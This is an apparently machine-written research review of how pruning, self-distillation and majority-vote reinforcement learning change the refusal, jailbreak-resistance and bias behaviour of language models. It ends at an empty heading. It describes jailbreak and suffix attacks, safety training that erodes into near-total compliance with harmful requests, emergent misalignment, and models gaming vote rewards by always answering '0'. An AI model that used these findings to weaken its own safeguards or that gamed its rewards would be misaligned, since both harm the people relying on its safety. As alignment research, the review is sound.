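Standard pruning methods remove weights to save computing resources without targeting any particular behavior, so a change in refusals is a side effect. A 2024 study found that light pruning made a well-aligned model refuse more jailbreaks and had almost no effect on a poorly aligned one, which looks like amplification. Later experiments mostly contradict that interpretation. The effect depends on which weights are removed, and heavy pruning tends to make a model's answers more random.

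### How Wanda chooses weights

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Magnitude pruning, the traditional method, removes the weights closest to zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023) points out that this ignores the size of the inputs. Suppose an output is 0.1 × 50 + 1 × 2, where 0.1 and 1 are the weights. The smaller weight contributes 5 and the larger one 2, so removing the smaller weight changes the output more.

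Their method, Wanda, scores the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* by multiplying its size by the norm of its input:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

The norm ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a sample of text, the calibration data. For each output, Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights until it reaches the chosen sparsity, the share of weights set to zero. This requires one pass over 128 passages of web text and no retraining. At 50% sparsity, Llama 2 70B's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 67.1% to 67.0%. Llama 2 7B's average fell from 59.7% to 56.2%, while magnitude pruning lowered it to 51.1%.

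Removing weights can strengthen a behavior if those weights made it less likely. Wanda is designed to preserve each layer's output on the calibration text, so it can remove weights that matter only for unusual prompts such as jailbreaks. That explains why pruning might change refusals, but not why it should increase them.

### The 2024 study

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, including cybercrime and hate speech, and inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates. They gave the 2,250 prompts to three chat models with 7 billion weights each. They pruned only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, using Wanda at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 classified the responses. Anything other than a refusal counted as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer was wrong or irrelevant.

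Llama 2 Chat was the safest model before pruning and improved the most, and its refusals rose by an average of 8.5% across the categories. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately. Mistral Instruct v0.2, which often refused nothing in some categories, did not improve. The benefit for Llama 2 Chat peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model refused less than before pruning. Hasan and colleagues concluded that the gain is proportional to a model's initial safety. They also wrote that pruning can be combined with other defenses, but did not test this.

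Their explanation is regularization. A simpler model tends to fit the peculiarities of its training data less closely and so to handle unfamiliar inputs better. On this view, pruning helps a model apply its safety training to jailbreaks that the training did not cover.

They offer three pieces of evidence. In the pruned Llama 2 Chat, attention was concentrated on fewer tokens, and the tokens of the harmful task attended more to one another and less to the surrounding jailbreak text. This measure also peaked at 20% sparsity. The match is suggestive, but it rests on four sparsity levels in one model, and no experiment changed the attention directly to test its effect on refusals. The pruned model also assigned a lower probability to the text of jailbreak templates.

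In linear regression on artificial data, pruning 30% of the coefficients significantly reduced the error on new data in nine of twelve settings, though never by more than about 2%. This shows that Wanda can act as a regularizer, but linear regression is so different from a chat model that the result is only weak evidence about refusals.

Regularization and amplification also predict different effects on a model with little safety training. The pruned model should refuse about as often as before if pruning extends safety training to new prompts, but even less often if pruning amplifies dispositions.

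### Amplification or a push

Mistral's flat result is consistent with both predictions, because the model already refused very few prompts. If a model refuses 1% of the 2,250 prompts, or about 22, a push of 0.4 in log-odds would raise this to about 33, and doubling the log-odds would lower it to zero. Either change would be hard to see in a bar chart. A plain push could therefore also produce large gains in the safer model and no visible gain in the least safe one, which often happens when researchers compare percentage points. With only three models, which also differ in their training data and methods, a correlation between initial safety and improvement is weak evidence.

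Hasan and colleagues also put requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, into their templates. Of 5,720 prompts, the unpruned Llama 2 Chat refused 5,699. The pruned model refused 5,706 at 20% sparsity and 5,695 at 30%. Pruning to 20% raised the log-odds of refusal by about 0.4, but failures fell only from 21 to 14, which could easily be chance.

If the step is real, it could be an addition of 0.4 to the starting log-odds of 5.6 or a multiplication by 1.07. The results on the first prompt set favor addition. If the 8.5% gain there means percentage points, a model with a starting refusal rate between 40% and 70% would have needed an addition of 0.34 to 0.45. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.07 would have raised a refusal rate of 70% only to 71.3%.

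The best sparsity was different under an automated attack, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The attack succeeded on four of ten requests against the unpruned model, none at 30% sparsity and four again at 40%. With only ten requests, the result at 30% is weak evidence that pruning helped, especially since that was the level at which refusals fell on both prompt sets.

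Heavier pruning has made safe models less safe. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to prune chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity. When they calibrated on general instructions, the success rate of attacks that add a string to the request rose from 9% to 24% in Llama 2 and from 1% to 13% in Llama 3. When they calibrated on harmful requests and refusals instead, the rates rose only to 13% and 4%. They detected refusals by keyword, so some attacks counted as successful may have produced useless text.

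Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss to a shift in the direction that represents refusal in the model's activations. Their own comparison complicates this explanation, because in both models the general instructions kept this direction closer to the original than the refusal data did, yet left the models less safe.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied Wanda to LLaVA 13B, which answers questions about images and text. This model started below even odds. The paper's judge separated real refusals from incoherent output, and the last column leaves out the incoherent responses.

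| Sparsity | Refused | Complied | Incoherent | Refusals among coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% | 36.4% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 28.2% |

A push toward compliance accounts for both this decline and the Llama models' loss of safety. Amplification would explain only LLaVA's decline, because LLaVA already complied with most of the harmful requests, while the Llama models refused most of theirs. The judge must also check for coherence. At 50% sparsity (bottom row), the compliance rate was lower than before pruning, but only because more than a fifth of the responses made no sense.

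### Bias and the collapse toward chance

The largest experiment on pruning and dispositions measured social bias instead of refusals. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used 12,148 questions whose context does not contain the answer. For example, a question might ask which of two people is bad with technology when the model is told only that one is old and the other is young. The options are a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "unknown", which is correct. They tested three chat models with random pruning, magnitude pruning and Wanda at four sparsity levels, and sampled five answers per question.

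The table shows the results for Wanda. The share of opposite answers is whatever the other two leave over.

| Model | Sparsity | Stereotyped | Unknown | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 6.5% | 92.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 33.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 28.2% | 60.5% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 40.5% | 26.5% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0% | 14.9% | 79.8% | 5.3% |
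| Phi-3.5-mini | 70% | 38.1% | 27.0% | 34.9% |

At 70% sparsity, Gemma gave each of the three answers almost exactly a third of the time, as a model guessing at random would, and the other two models came close. Gemma's stereotyped answers increased fivefold, but the opposite answers increased far more. Its ratio of stereotyped to opposite answers fell from about 11 before pruning to 1 afterwards. The ratio also fell from 2.5 to 1.2 in Mistral and from 2.8 to 1.1 in Phi. Pruning mostly destroyed the models' ability to recognize that the text did not contain the answer, and weakened their preference for stereotyped answers over the opposite ones. The title's word "amplifies" is misleading for this result because the models moved toward random guessing.

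Random pruning supports this reading. It ruined the models' ability to predict text, and at 50% sparsity all three gave stereotyped answers 31% to 34% of the time in every category of question.

Mistral at 50% sparsity needs a different explanation. Its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, well above chance, while Gemma stayed at 6.5% and Phi fell from 14.9% to 14.4%. Mistral was the most biased model before pruning, so this again resembles amplification. Mistral also remained fluent, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%. A developer who checked only perplexity would therefore have missed the change.

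However, Mistral's most common answer before pruning was "unknown". Amplification would have made that answer more common, but instead the log-odds of a stereotyped answer rose by 1.0, which made it more likely than not. The results by category also count against amplification. Questions about age started with the highest share of stereotyped answers, 44.6%, and had the smallest increase in log-odds, 0.7. Questions about race started with the lowest share, 18.1%, and their log-odds increased by 1.2. Amplification would have lowered both shares. Pruning pushed only Mistral toward stereotypes, and the experiment does not show why the other two models did not shift in the same way.

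Rath and Maliakkal also tracked questions to which a model had given no stereotyped answers in five attempts before pruning. At 70% sparsity, the models gave at least one stereotyped answer to 48% to 59% of these questions, depending on the model. They describe this as genuinely new bias, but guessing would produce similar figures. A model that guessed afresh each time would give at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts to 87% of questions, while one that kept repeating its first guess would do so for 33%. The experiment's low temperature (0.3) makes repeated answers likely, so guessing should produce a result between the two.

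At 50% sparsity the figure was 41% for Mistral, 8% for Phi and 1% for Gemma. At 10% sparsity it was below 1.2% in every model, so chance differences between draws explain little of Mistral's increase. For many of these questions, pruning made a previously rare answer noticeably more common. This is the opposite of amplifying an existing disposition, and where the answer became likely, it is closer to instilling a new one.

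In other models, pruning does not shift answers in a consistent direction. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the weights and measured how often models correctly answered "not stated" on two bias tests. On the first test, UnQover, Wanda moved all three models' rates toward 50%, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's from 73.2% to 61.5% and raising Llama 3.1 8B's from 30.1% to 42.0% and Vicuna 1.5's from 17.4% to 20.6%. Magnitude pruning lowered all three rates. On the second test, which used the same type of question as Rath and Maliakkal's experiment, Wanda lowered the rate for Llama and Vicuna and slightly raised it for Qwen.

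The effect of pruning depends even on where the zeros fall. Proskurina and colleagues also pruned half of Qwen's weights with SparseGPT, a method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. When the zeros could fall anywhere, Qwen's UnQover score rose to 78.4%. When exactly two of every four neighboring weights had to be zero, a pattern that some chips can process faster, the score dropped to 28.5%, slightly below chance.

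### Targeted pruning

Developers can also choose which weights to prune based on their role in a particular behavior. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons greatly weakened its safety with little effect on its general abilities. The paper's training method gradually removes the neurons most important for safety and fine-tunes the model to behave safely without them, so that safe behavior comes to depend on more of the network.

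Removing weights that contribute to harmful responses has the opposite effect. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected safe and unsafe responses from a model and calculated a Wanda score for each weight on both sets, counting only the response tokens. The method removes weights with a high ratio of unsafe score to safe score. It prunes one part of the network at a time, recalculates the scores and stops once about 3% of the weights are gone.

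They tested it on Mistral Instruct v0.2, the model that general pruning had failed to improve. Refusals of plain harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. Because the model already refused more than half of these requests, the change could reflect either amplification or a push. The jailbreak results favor a push, because three of four automated attacks had succeeded slightly more than half the time, and their success rates fell to between 13.5% and 21.8%. A considerable drawback was that refusals of harmless requests doubled from 22.7% to 46.0%.

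Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed to remove far fewer weights, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000. Their score estimates how much less likely a harmful response would become without a given weight *W*:

increase in loss ≈ −W × ∂L/∂W

The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, and the derivative measures how *L* changes with the weight. They removed the weights with the largest estimated increase in loss, except those also important for ordinary tasks.

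Pruning sharply reduced harmful output in all three main models, even when the researchers had disabled refusals and written the start of the harmful answer. In that condition the pruned models often produced incoherent text, so the effect can't be only a stronger disposition to refuse. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses, so most of the underlying knowledge had survived. General abilities also mostly survived, but the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

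The method worked best on aligned models. Removing the weights behind harmful responses damaged other abilities more in models without alignment training. Successive training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B suggest that this difference comes from training on preferences between responses. Only after that stage could the researchers impair harmful output, beyond its dependence on refusal, without a matching loss elsewhere. They could not do so in Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit alignment training, once refusals were disabled. Targeted pruning may therefore help least in the models with the weakest safety, for a reason unrelated to amplification.

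Orgad and colleagues also used targeted pruning to limit emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and identified the weights that contributed to the resulting responses. They then removed those weights from the original models and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice, but their misbehavior spread much less to other subjects. Removing weights identified from one kind of advice often limited the spread from another. Removing random weights or the weights behind ordinary harmful responses did not limit the spread.

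## Self-distillation and training on majority votes

When a model trains on its own outputs over several rounds, each round starts from the model the previous one produced, so a small effect can grow. In mathematics, this training mostly strengthens the answers a model already favors. This is only partly true of refusals. In one experiment, models trained on their own safe answers came to comply with nearly every harmful request.

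### Self-distillation in regression

Self-distillation means training a model to match its own outputs. Researchers had noticed that a neural network retrained on its own predictions often became more accurate, although the predictions contained no new information about the task. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, offered an explanation based on regression, where the task is to fit a function to data points. A regularized fit trades accuracy against simplicity by choosing the function *f* that minimizes

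(1/K) × Σ (f(x_k) − y_k)² + c × R(f)

Here *K* is the number of data points, *R* is a penalty that is larger for more complicated functions, and *c* is the weight of the penalty. The data can be split into separate patterns, and the fitted function keeps a fraction of each:

fraction kept = d/(c + d)

The number *d* is large for patterns that incur little penalty, such as smooth curves, and small for jagged ones. With c = 1, a pattern with d = 9 keeps 0.9 of its size and a pattern with d = 1 keeps 0.5.

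Self-distillation replaces the data with the fitted values and fits again. If *c* stays the same, three rounds turn the factor of 0.9 into 0.73 and the factor of 0.5 into 0.13, so the weaker pattern shrinks much more. A few rounds can therefore remove noise, but further rounds also remove real structure.

Mobahi and colleagues hold the permitted training error fixed instead of *c*. As the targets shrink, *c* has to grow to produce the same error, so later rounds shrink the patterns faster. Eventually the targets are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere is within the permitted error, and the fit collapses. With eleven noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after four fits. The effect was milder in image classifiers, whose accuracy on new images rose and then fell over about ten rounds.

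"Amplifies" in the paper's title refers to the penalty. No pattern grows, but the strongest ones make up an increasing share of what remains. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models. A language model trained to match its own exact probabilities would not change, because it already matches them. Practical methods therefore add something to the training loop, such as a vote among the model's answers, a sharper target or extra text in the prompt.

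### Rewarding the majority answer

Voting is easy in mathematics because a program can extract the final answer from each solution and count the answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such votes to train models on test questions without using the correct answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems.

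He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what one step of this training does. They assume the standard objective, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the current model. Under that objective, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If *L* is the log-odds of that answer,

L′ = L + 1/β

A real training step covers only part of this distance. The formula describes a push whose direction depends on the starting model. With two possible answers, the push always leads away from even odds, as amplification does, but an answer at 51% gets the same push as one at 90%. Doubling the log-odds would move the 51% answer only to 52%. With many possible answers, one with a 30% share can win the vote, and a push of 1 in log-odds would then raise it to 54%.

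He and colleagues prove that the probability of the winning answer approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and every step makes it more likely. Training then converges on whichever answer was most common at the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, collecting more votes does not correct a wrong majority. If a model is right 40% of the time, more votes make the label more consistently wrong. A majority of 15 votes gives the right label 21% of the time, and a majority of 63 votes does so only about 5% of the time. Telling whether a confident majority is right requires outside information.

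An experiment by He and colleagues supports this account. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems. They rewarded solutions for a high average log-probability instead of using votes, but the theory predicts the same kind of sharpening. On 22 of the problems, the answer at temperature 0 stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident in it. On the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

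Strengthening the model's most common answer to each question can't explain all of the gains on benchmarks. If training did nothing else, a single answer could at best become as accurate as the starting model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen model, after training on a set of competition problems (AMC), beat its original majority-vote score by more than 20 points.

Training on one problem must therefore change the answers to others. He et al. trained their model on six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, yet its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Some of the transfer may come from habits that help on any problem, such as brevity. On the easiest MATH500 problems, the smaller model in Zuo et al. shortened its solutions from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so fewer solutions were presumably cut off.

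Wrong labels also do less damage than one might expect, because the rewards based on them are often still correct. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers to hard problems are scattered, so a solution that disagrees with a wrong label is usually wrong too, and its reward of 0 is correct.

This protection does not last. When He and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first matched or exceeded what training with the true answers achieved, then fell while the rewards kept rising. Training collapsed this way in nearly all the settings they tried, after about 1,000 steps in the most stable one. Runs on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, apparently because they changed the model much less.

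*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to wrong labels. Label accuracy declined steadily before performance dropped sharply, and training remained stable when the researchers masked the wrong labels. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out the extreme case, in which a model answers "0" to every problem and always gets the full reward.

### Majority votes and refusals

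In deployment, some of the prompts a model trains on might be harmful. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by mixing jailbreak prompts into the AMC problems at a ratio of six to ten. Five small chat models were trained on three collections of jailbreaks, including one designed to work on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the compliance rate before and after training, measured on other prompts from the same collection.

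| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Attacks designed for Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Compliance fell in 13 of the 15 settings, stayed at 1% in one and rose from 82% to 94% in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces whichever behavior dominates at the start. That explanation fits the twelve settings where compliance began below 50%, but a push toward refusal would fit them too. The three settings that began above 50% can distinguish the two explanations, and their results are mixed. Compliance rose in one, barely changed in another and fell from 74% to 0% in the third.

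Averaging over requests can't explain the fall to 0. For the average to reach 74%, the model must have complied more than half the time on at least 48% of the requests. Amplification would have raised compliance on those requests, which alone would have kept the average at 48% or more.

The rise from 82% to 94% is less certain, because starting rates for the same model and collection sometimes differ considerably between the paper's experiments. For example, Llama 3.2 1B began at 0% on the attacks designed for Llama 3 8B in one experiment and at 18% in another. Noise or the choice of test prompts could therefore explain part of the 12-point rise.

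Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how the software counts votes, which is by using the last token of each response as its label. Refusals tend to end alike, while compliant answers end in many different ways. If 17 of 64 responses are refusals with the same ending, and no other ending occurs more than ten times, refusal wins the vote with a 27% share. Uniform wording also gives refusals an advantage in sharpening, where the most likely single response can be a refusal even if the model usually complies.

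This explanation could account for the fall from 74% to 0%, but the researchers did not report how the votes divided. It also does not explain why the same set of attacks gave such different results in the other two models. When the researchers gave the same empty label to every response without a numerical answer, refusals sometimes increased more, but not consistently across models and attacks.

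One run with Qwen2.5 0.5B gives better evidence that the votes on harmful prompts cause at least some of the change. Khattar and colleagues withheld the reward whenever the winning label was not a number, and refusals no longer increased. Llama 3.2 3B is an exception, because training on mathematics alone lowered its compliance on WildJailbreak from 35% to 5%, a larger drop than when the training data included jailbreaks.

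The added prompts also reduced the models' gains in mathematics. Accuracy was 1.5 to 14.0 points lower than with training on AMC alone, even though longer runs gave the models the same exposure to the AMC problems. Llama 3 8B started at 6.5%, reached 14.0% with AMC alone and fell to 0% with the attacks designed for it. In the training logs, the models reused stock phrases across problems. Llama 3.2 1B often wrote that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0, much like the extreme case above.

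Harmless prompts had the opposite effect on safety. Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions and measured compliance on JailbreakV-28k again.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 38% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 25% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 22% | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 20% | +1.8 |
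| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 3% | +1.1 |

All five models refused most of these jailbreaks at the start, so amplifying that disposition would have lowered compliance. The researchers suggest that rewards for following harmless instructions made the models more willing to follow instructions in general, which weakened their disposition to refuse. The dominant behavior on the training prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how training affects behavior on other prompts.

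### Self-distillation with a fixed teacher

In self-distillation of language models, the teacher and student usually start with the same weights. The teacher sees the prompt and some extra context, such as an instruction or feedback, while the student sees only the prompt. The student is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities, so it learns to respond as if it had seen the extra context.

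The two main versions differ in who writes the response *y* and in the direction of the KL divergence:

On-policy loss = Σ KL(student ‖ teacher), averaged over responses from the student

Off-policy loss = Σ KL(teacher ‖ student), averaged over responses from the teacher

The sum runs over the positions *t* in the response. At each position, the student's distribution is p(· | x, y_<t) and the teacher's is p(· | x, f, y_<t), where y_<t is the response tokens before position *t*. Training adjusts only the student's side of the divergence. Otherwise the teacher could learn to ignore the context, which would reduce the loss without teaching the student anything.

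If the teacher stays frozen, the student can learn only what the context already does, so the outcome is fairly predictable. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes giving a frozen teacher a safety context, which the researchers chose by measuring how often it turned the model's unsafe responses into safe ones. The students balanced safety and reasoning better than models trained on fixed examples from themselves or with an outside teacher, and small models gained the most. The method seems to push the model toward refusal by an amount that depends on the context.

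Self-distillation can also amplify in nearly the strict sense if the target is a sharper version of the model itself. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, trained models toward the power distribution of a frozen teacher, which could be a copy of the starting model. They then tested how much sharpening the student had absorbed by fitting a line to its token probabilities:

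ln p_new(v) = a × ln p_old(v) − constant

For a choice between two tokens, the slope *a* is the factor *k* in the definition of amplification, and a slope of 1 means no change. The slope ranged from 1.19 to 2.02, depending on the weight of one loss term. Ordinary on-policy distillation toward a low-temperature teacher gave a slope of 1.14. Even the highest slope was well below the target exponent of 4, but training still raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23.0 points.

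### Progressive misalignment

The main counterexample to amplification comes from self-distillation in which the teacher changes too. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) updated the teacher after every step, so it was always the current model plus a cue. They began with 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B either refused or answered safely. The cues were short phrases unrelated to the request, "Excellent" and "I like Owls". As a control, they also used "Do not help with my request".

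The cue "Excellent" with the off-policy loss raised compliance on 440 other harmful requests from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. The on-policy loss raised compliance less, to 47–57% with "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen3 with the owl cue. The control cue left compliance about the same or lowered it. Scores on grade-school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a developer who checked only general abilities would have missed the change.

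The log-odds of compliance rose by 3.8 in Phi-4 and 4.3 in Qwen3, which neither amplification nor a simple push predicts. Both models refused most of the test requests at the start, so amplification would have made them refuse more. A push should go in the direction of the cue's own effect, but adding either harmless cue to the original models' prompts left compliance unchanged or reduced it. For the many requests that the models had almost always refused, the change is closer to instilling a disposition, although the knowledge in the harmful answers must have come from earlier training.

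These figures describe the models at their worst, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest scores on separate validation questions. They first excluded checkpoints where more than 5% of the responses were broken text. Longer training eventually produced nonsense, such as endless repetition of the cue. Choosing the checkpoint this way inflates the figures somewhat, but it can't explain an increase of more than 60 points.

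Two comparisons show that the cue and the safe answers were not enough to raise compliance without repeated updates to the teacher. Compliance fell slightly when the researchers fine-tuned the original models on the 20 safe answers that the first teacher had written. It also did not rise when they ran off-policy self-distillation with the teacher frozen at its starting point.

The effect appeared even when some of the training prompts were harmless. The next table shows compliance after training with the cue "Excellent" on 20 prompts, a mix of harmful prompts and randomly chosen harmless questions, such as how many days a leap year has.

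| Model and loss | Before | 75% harmful | 50% harmful | 25% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, off-policy | 31% | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3 14B, on-policy | 31% | 49% | 48% | 14% |
| Phi-4 14B, off-policy | 26% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| Phi-4 14B, on-policy | 26% | 79% | 98% | 75% |

Each result in the table comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little. The only clearly large difference is for Qwen3 with the on-policy loss and 25% harmful prompts, where compliance fell by more than half.

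Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts alone did not make the models less safe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then selected harmless prompts by estimating how much a training step on each would raise the probability of harmful answers relative to safe ones. Training on the selected prompts raised compliance to between 53% and 83%, depending on the model and the loss. This shows that models can become less safe without harmful prompts, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen by accident, because the prompts were selected to cause it.

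A more realistic version replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, played by Qwen3 8B with instructions to be positive, accept refusals and not press for an answer. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% with the off-policy loss and 55% with the on-policy loss. In the on-policy version, the user praised whatever the model wrote, including unsafe answers once they began to appear, but that praise does not explain how the first unsafe answers arose.

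Larger models changed more. With "Excellent" and the off-policy loss, compliance fell slightly in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) and rose by 64 points in the largest (32 billion). The smaller models complied more often at the start, which left less room for an increase, but that doesn't explain why the smallest model's compliance fell. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their context. If so, the cue would create a larger gap between teacher and student, and therefore a stronger training signal.

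They tentatively attribute the whole effect to the cue slightly shifting the probabilities of the first few tokens, a shift that grows with repeated distillation. For example, suppose a model opens with a standard refusal 99.7% of the time, which is 5.8 in log-odds, and the cue subtracts 0.2 from that. With a frozen teacher, the student would end at 99.6%, a change nobody would notice. If the teacher also took on each shift and the cue kept subtracting 0.2, the rate would fall to 45% after thirty rounds.

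The arithmetic explains why freezing the teacher prevents the problem and why testing the cue once might not reveal it, but not why the shift should favor compliance. A steady push toward compliance should have been visible on requests that the original models refused only some of the time, yet adding the cue did not raise average compliance. The cue may at first change something else, such as the tone or wording of refusals, and only later make refusals weaker.

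The measurements support the explanation weakly at best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models was concentrated in the first few tokens of each answer. But refusals and compliant answers usually begin differently, so almost any training that made a model comply would produce this pattern.

Many of Phi-4's original safe answers opened with an offer of help and then turned to something harmless, such as advice on securing one's own accounts. Qwen3 14B flatly refused 19 of the 20 training requests, yet its compliance rose almost as much as Phi-4's. This rules out the simple explanation that distillation raised compliance by reinforcing the helpful openings without the safe content that followed.

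## Whether reinforcement learning adds dispositions or selects among them

Researchers credit reinforcement learning with teaching models something new more often than any other method, so it is the natural test case for whether training can instill new dispositions. In theory, its ideal result only changes how likely the model is to give responses that it could already give before training. But in experiments with small models, it has produced solutions that the starting model almost never gave, as long as the model found a few of them by chance during training.

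### The optimum under a penalty

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained model close to the starting model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability for response *y*, q(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then maximizes

(average of r(y) over responses from q) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)), so both terms fit inside a single logarithm:

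−β × Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / (p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) )

Dividing p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) by its sum over all responses, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

p\*(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β × ln Z − β × KL(*q* ‖ p\*). The first term does not depend on *q*, and the divergence is zero when *q* equals p\* and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when *q* equals p\*, which is the starting distribution multiplied by the exponential of reward over penalty weight.

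Under this formula, a response with zero probability stays at zero, however large its reward, and two responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1/β, the same increase that majority voting gives to the winning answer. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 reaches 96%, while one at 1 in a billion reaches about 1 in 45,000.

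Whether reinforcement learning amplifies the starting model's dispositions depends on the reward. If the reward is the starting model's own log-probability, ln p(y), the formula gives the power distribution, proportional to p(y)^(1 + 1/β). By contrast, a reward for correct answers makes them more likely even where the starting model is usually wrong.

### How real training departs from the optimum

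Since a language model gives every permitted response some probability, the practical obstacle is sampling. Training can reward only what the model actually writes. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, analyze its effect on any feature of a response, such as a particular shortcut. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the change is proportional to

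(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

If every response in the group fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Reinforcement learning can get around this obstacle over repeated rounds, because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt and training on easy problems therefore also changes the answers to hard ones. For example, a model that gets each step right 25% of the time almost never completes a ten-step solution, but it solves one in sixteen two-step problems, which is often enough to earn rewards. Training on the two-step problems can make each step reliable enough for the model to complete ten-step solutions, even if no ten-step solution has earned a reward before.

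Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning can also favor one of several equally good responses. In the simplest form, each update changes a response's score in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If one correct response has a probability of 40% and another 20%, the first one's score rises twice as much, and the gap widens. The research group Geodesic illustrates this "rich-get-richer" dynamic in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

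### Comparing many attempts

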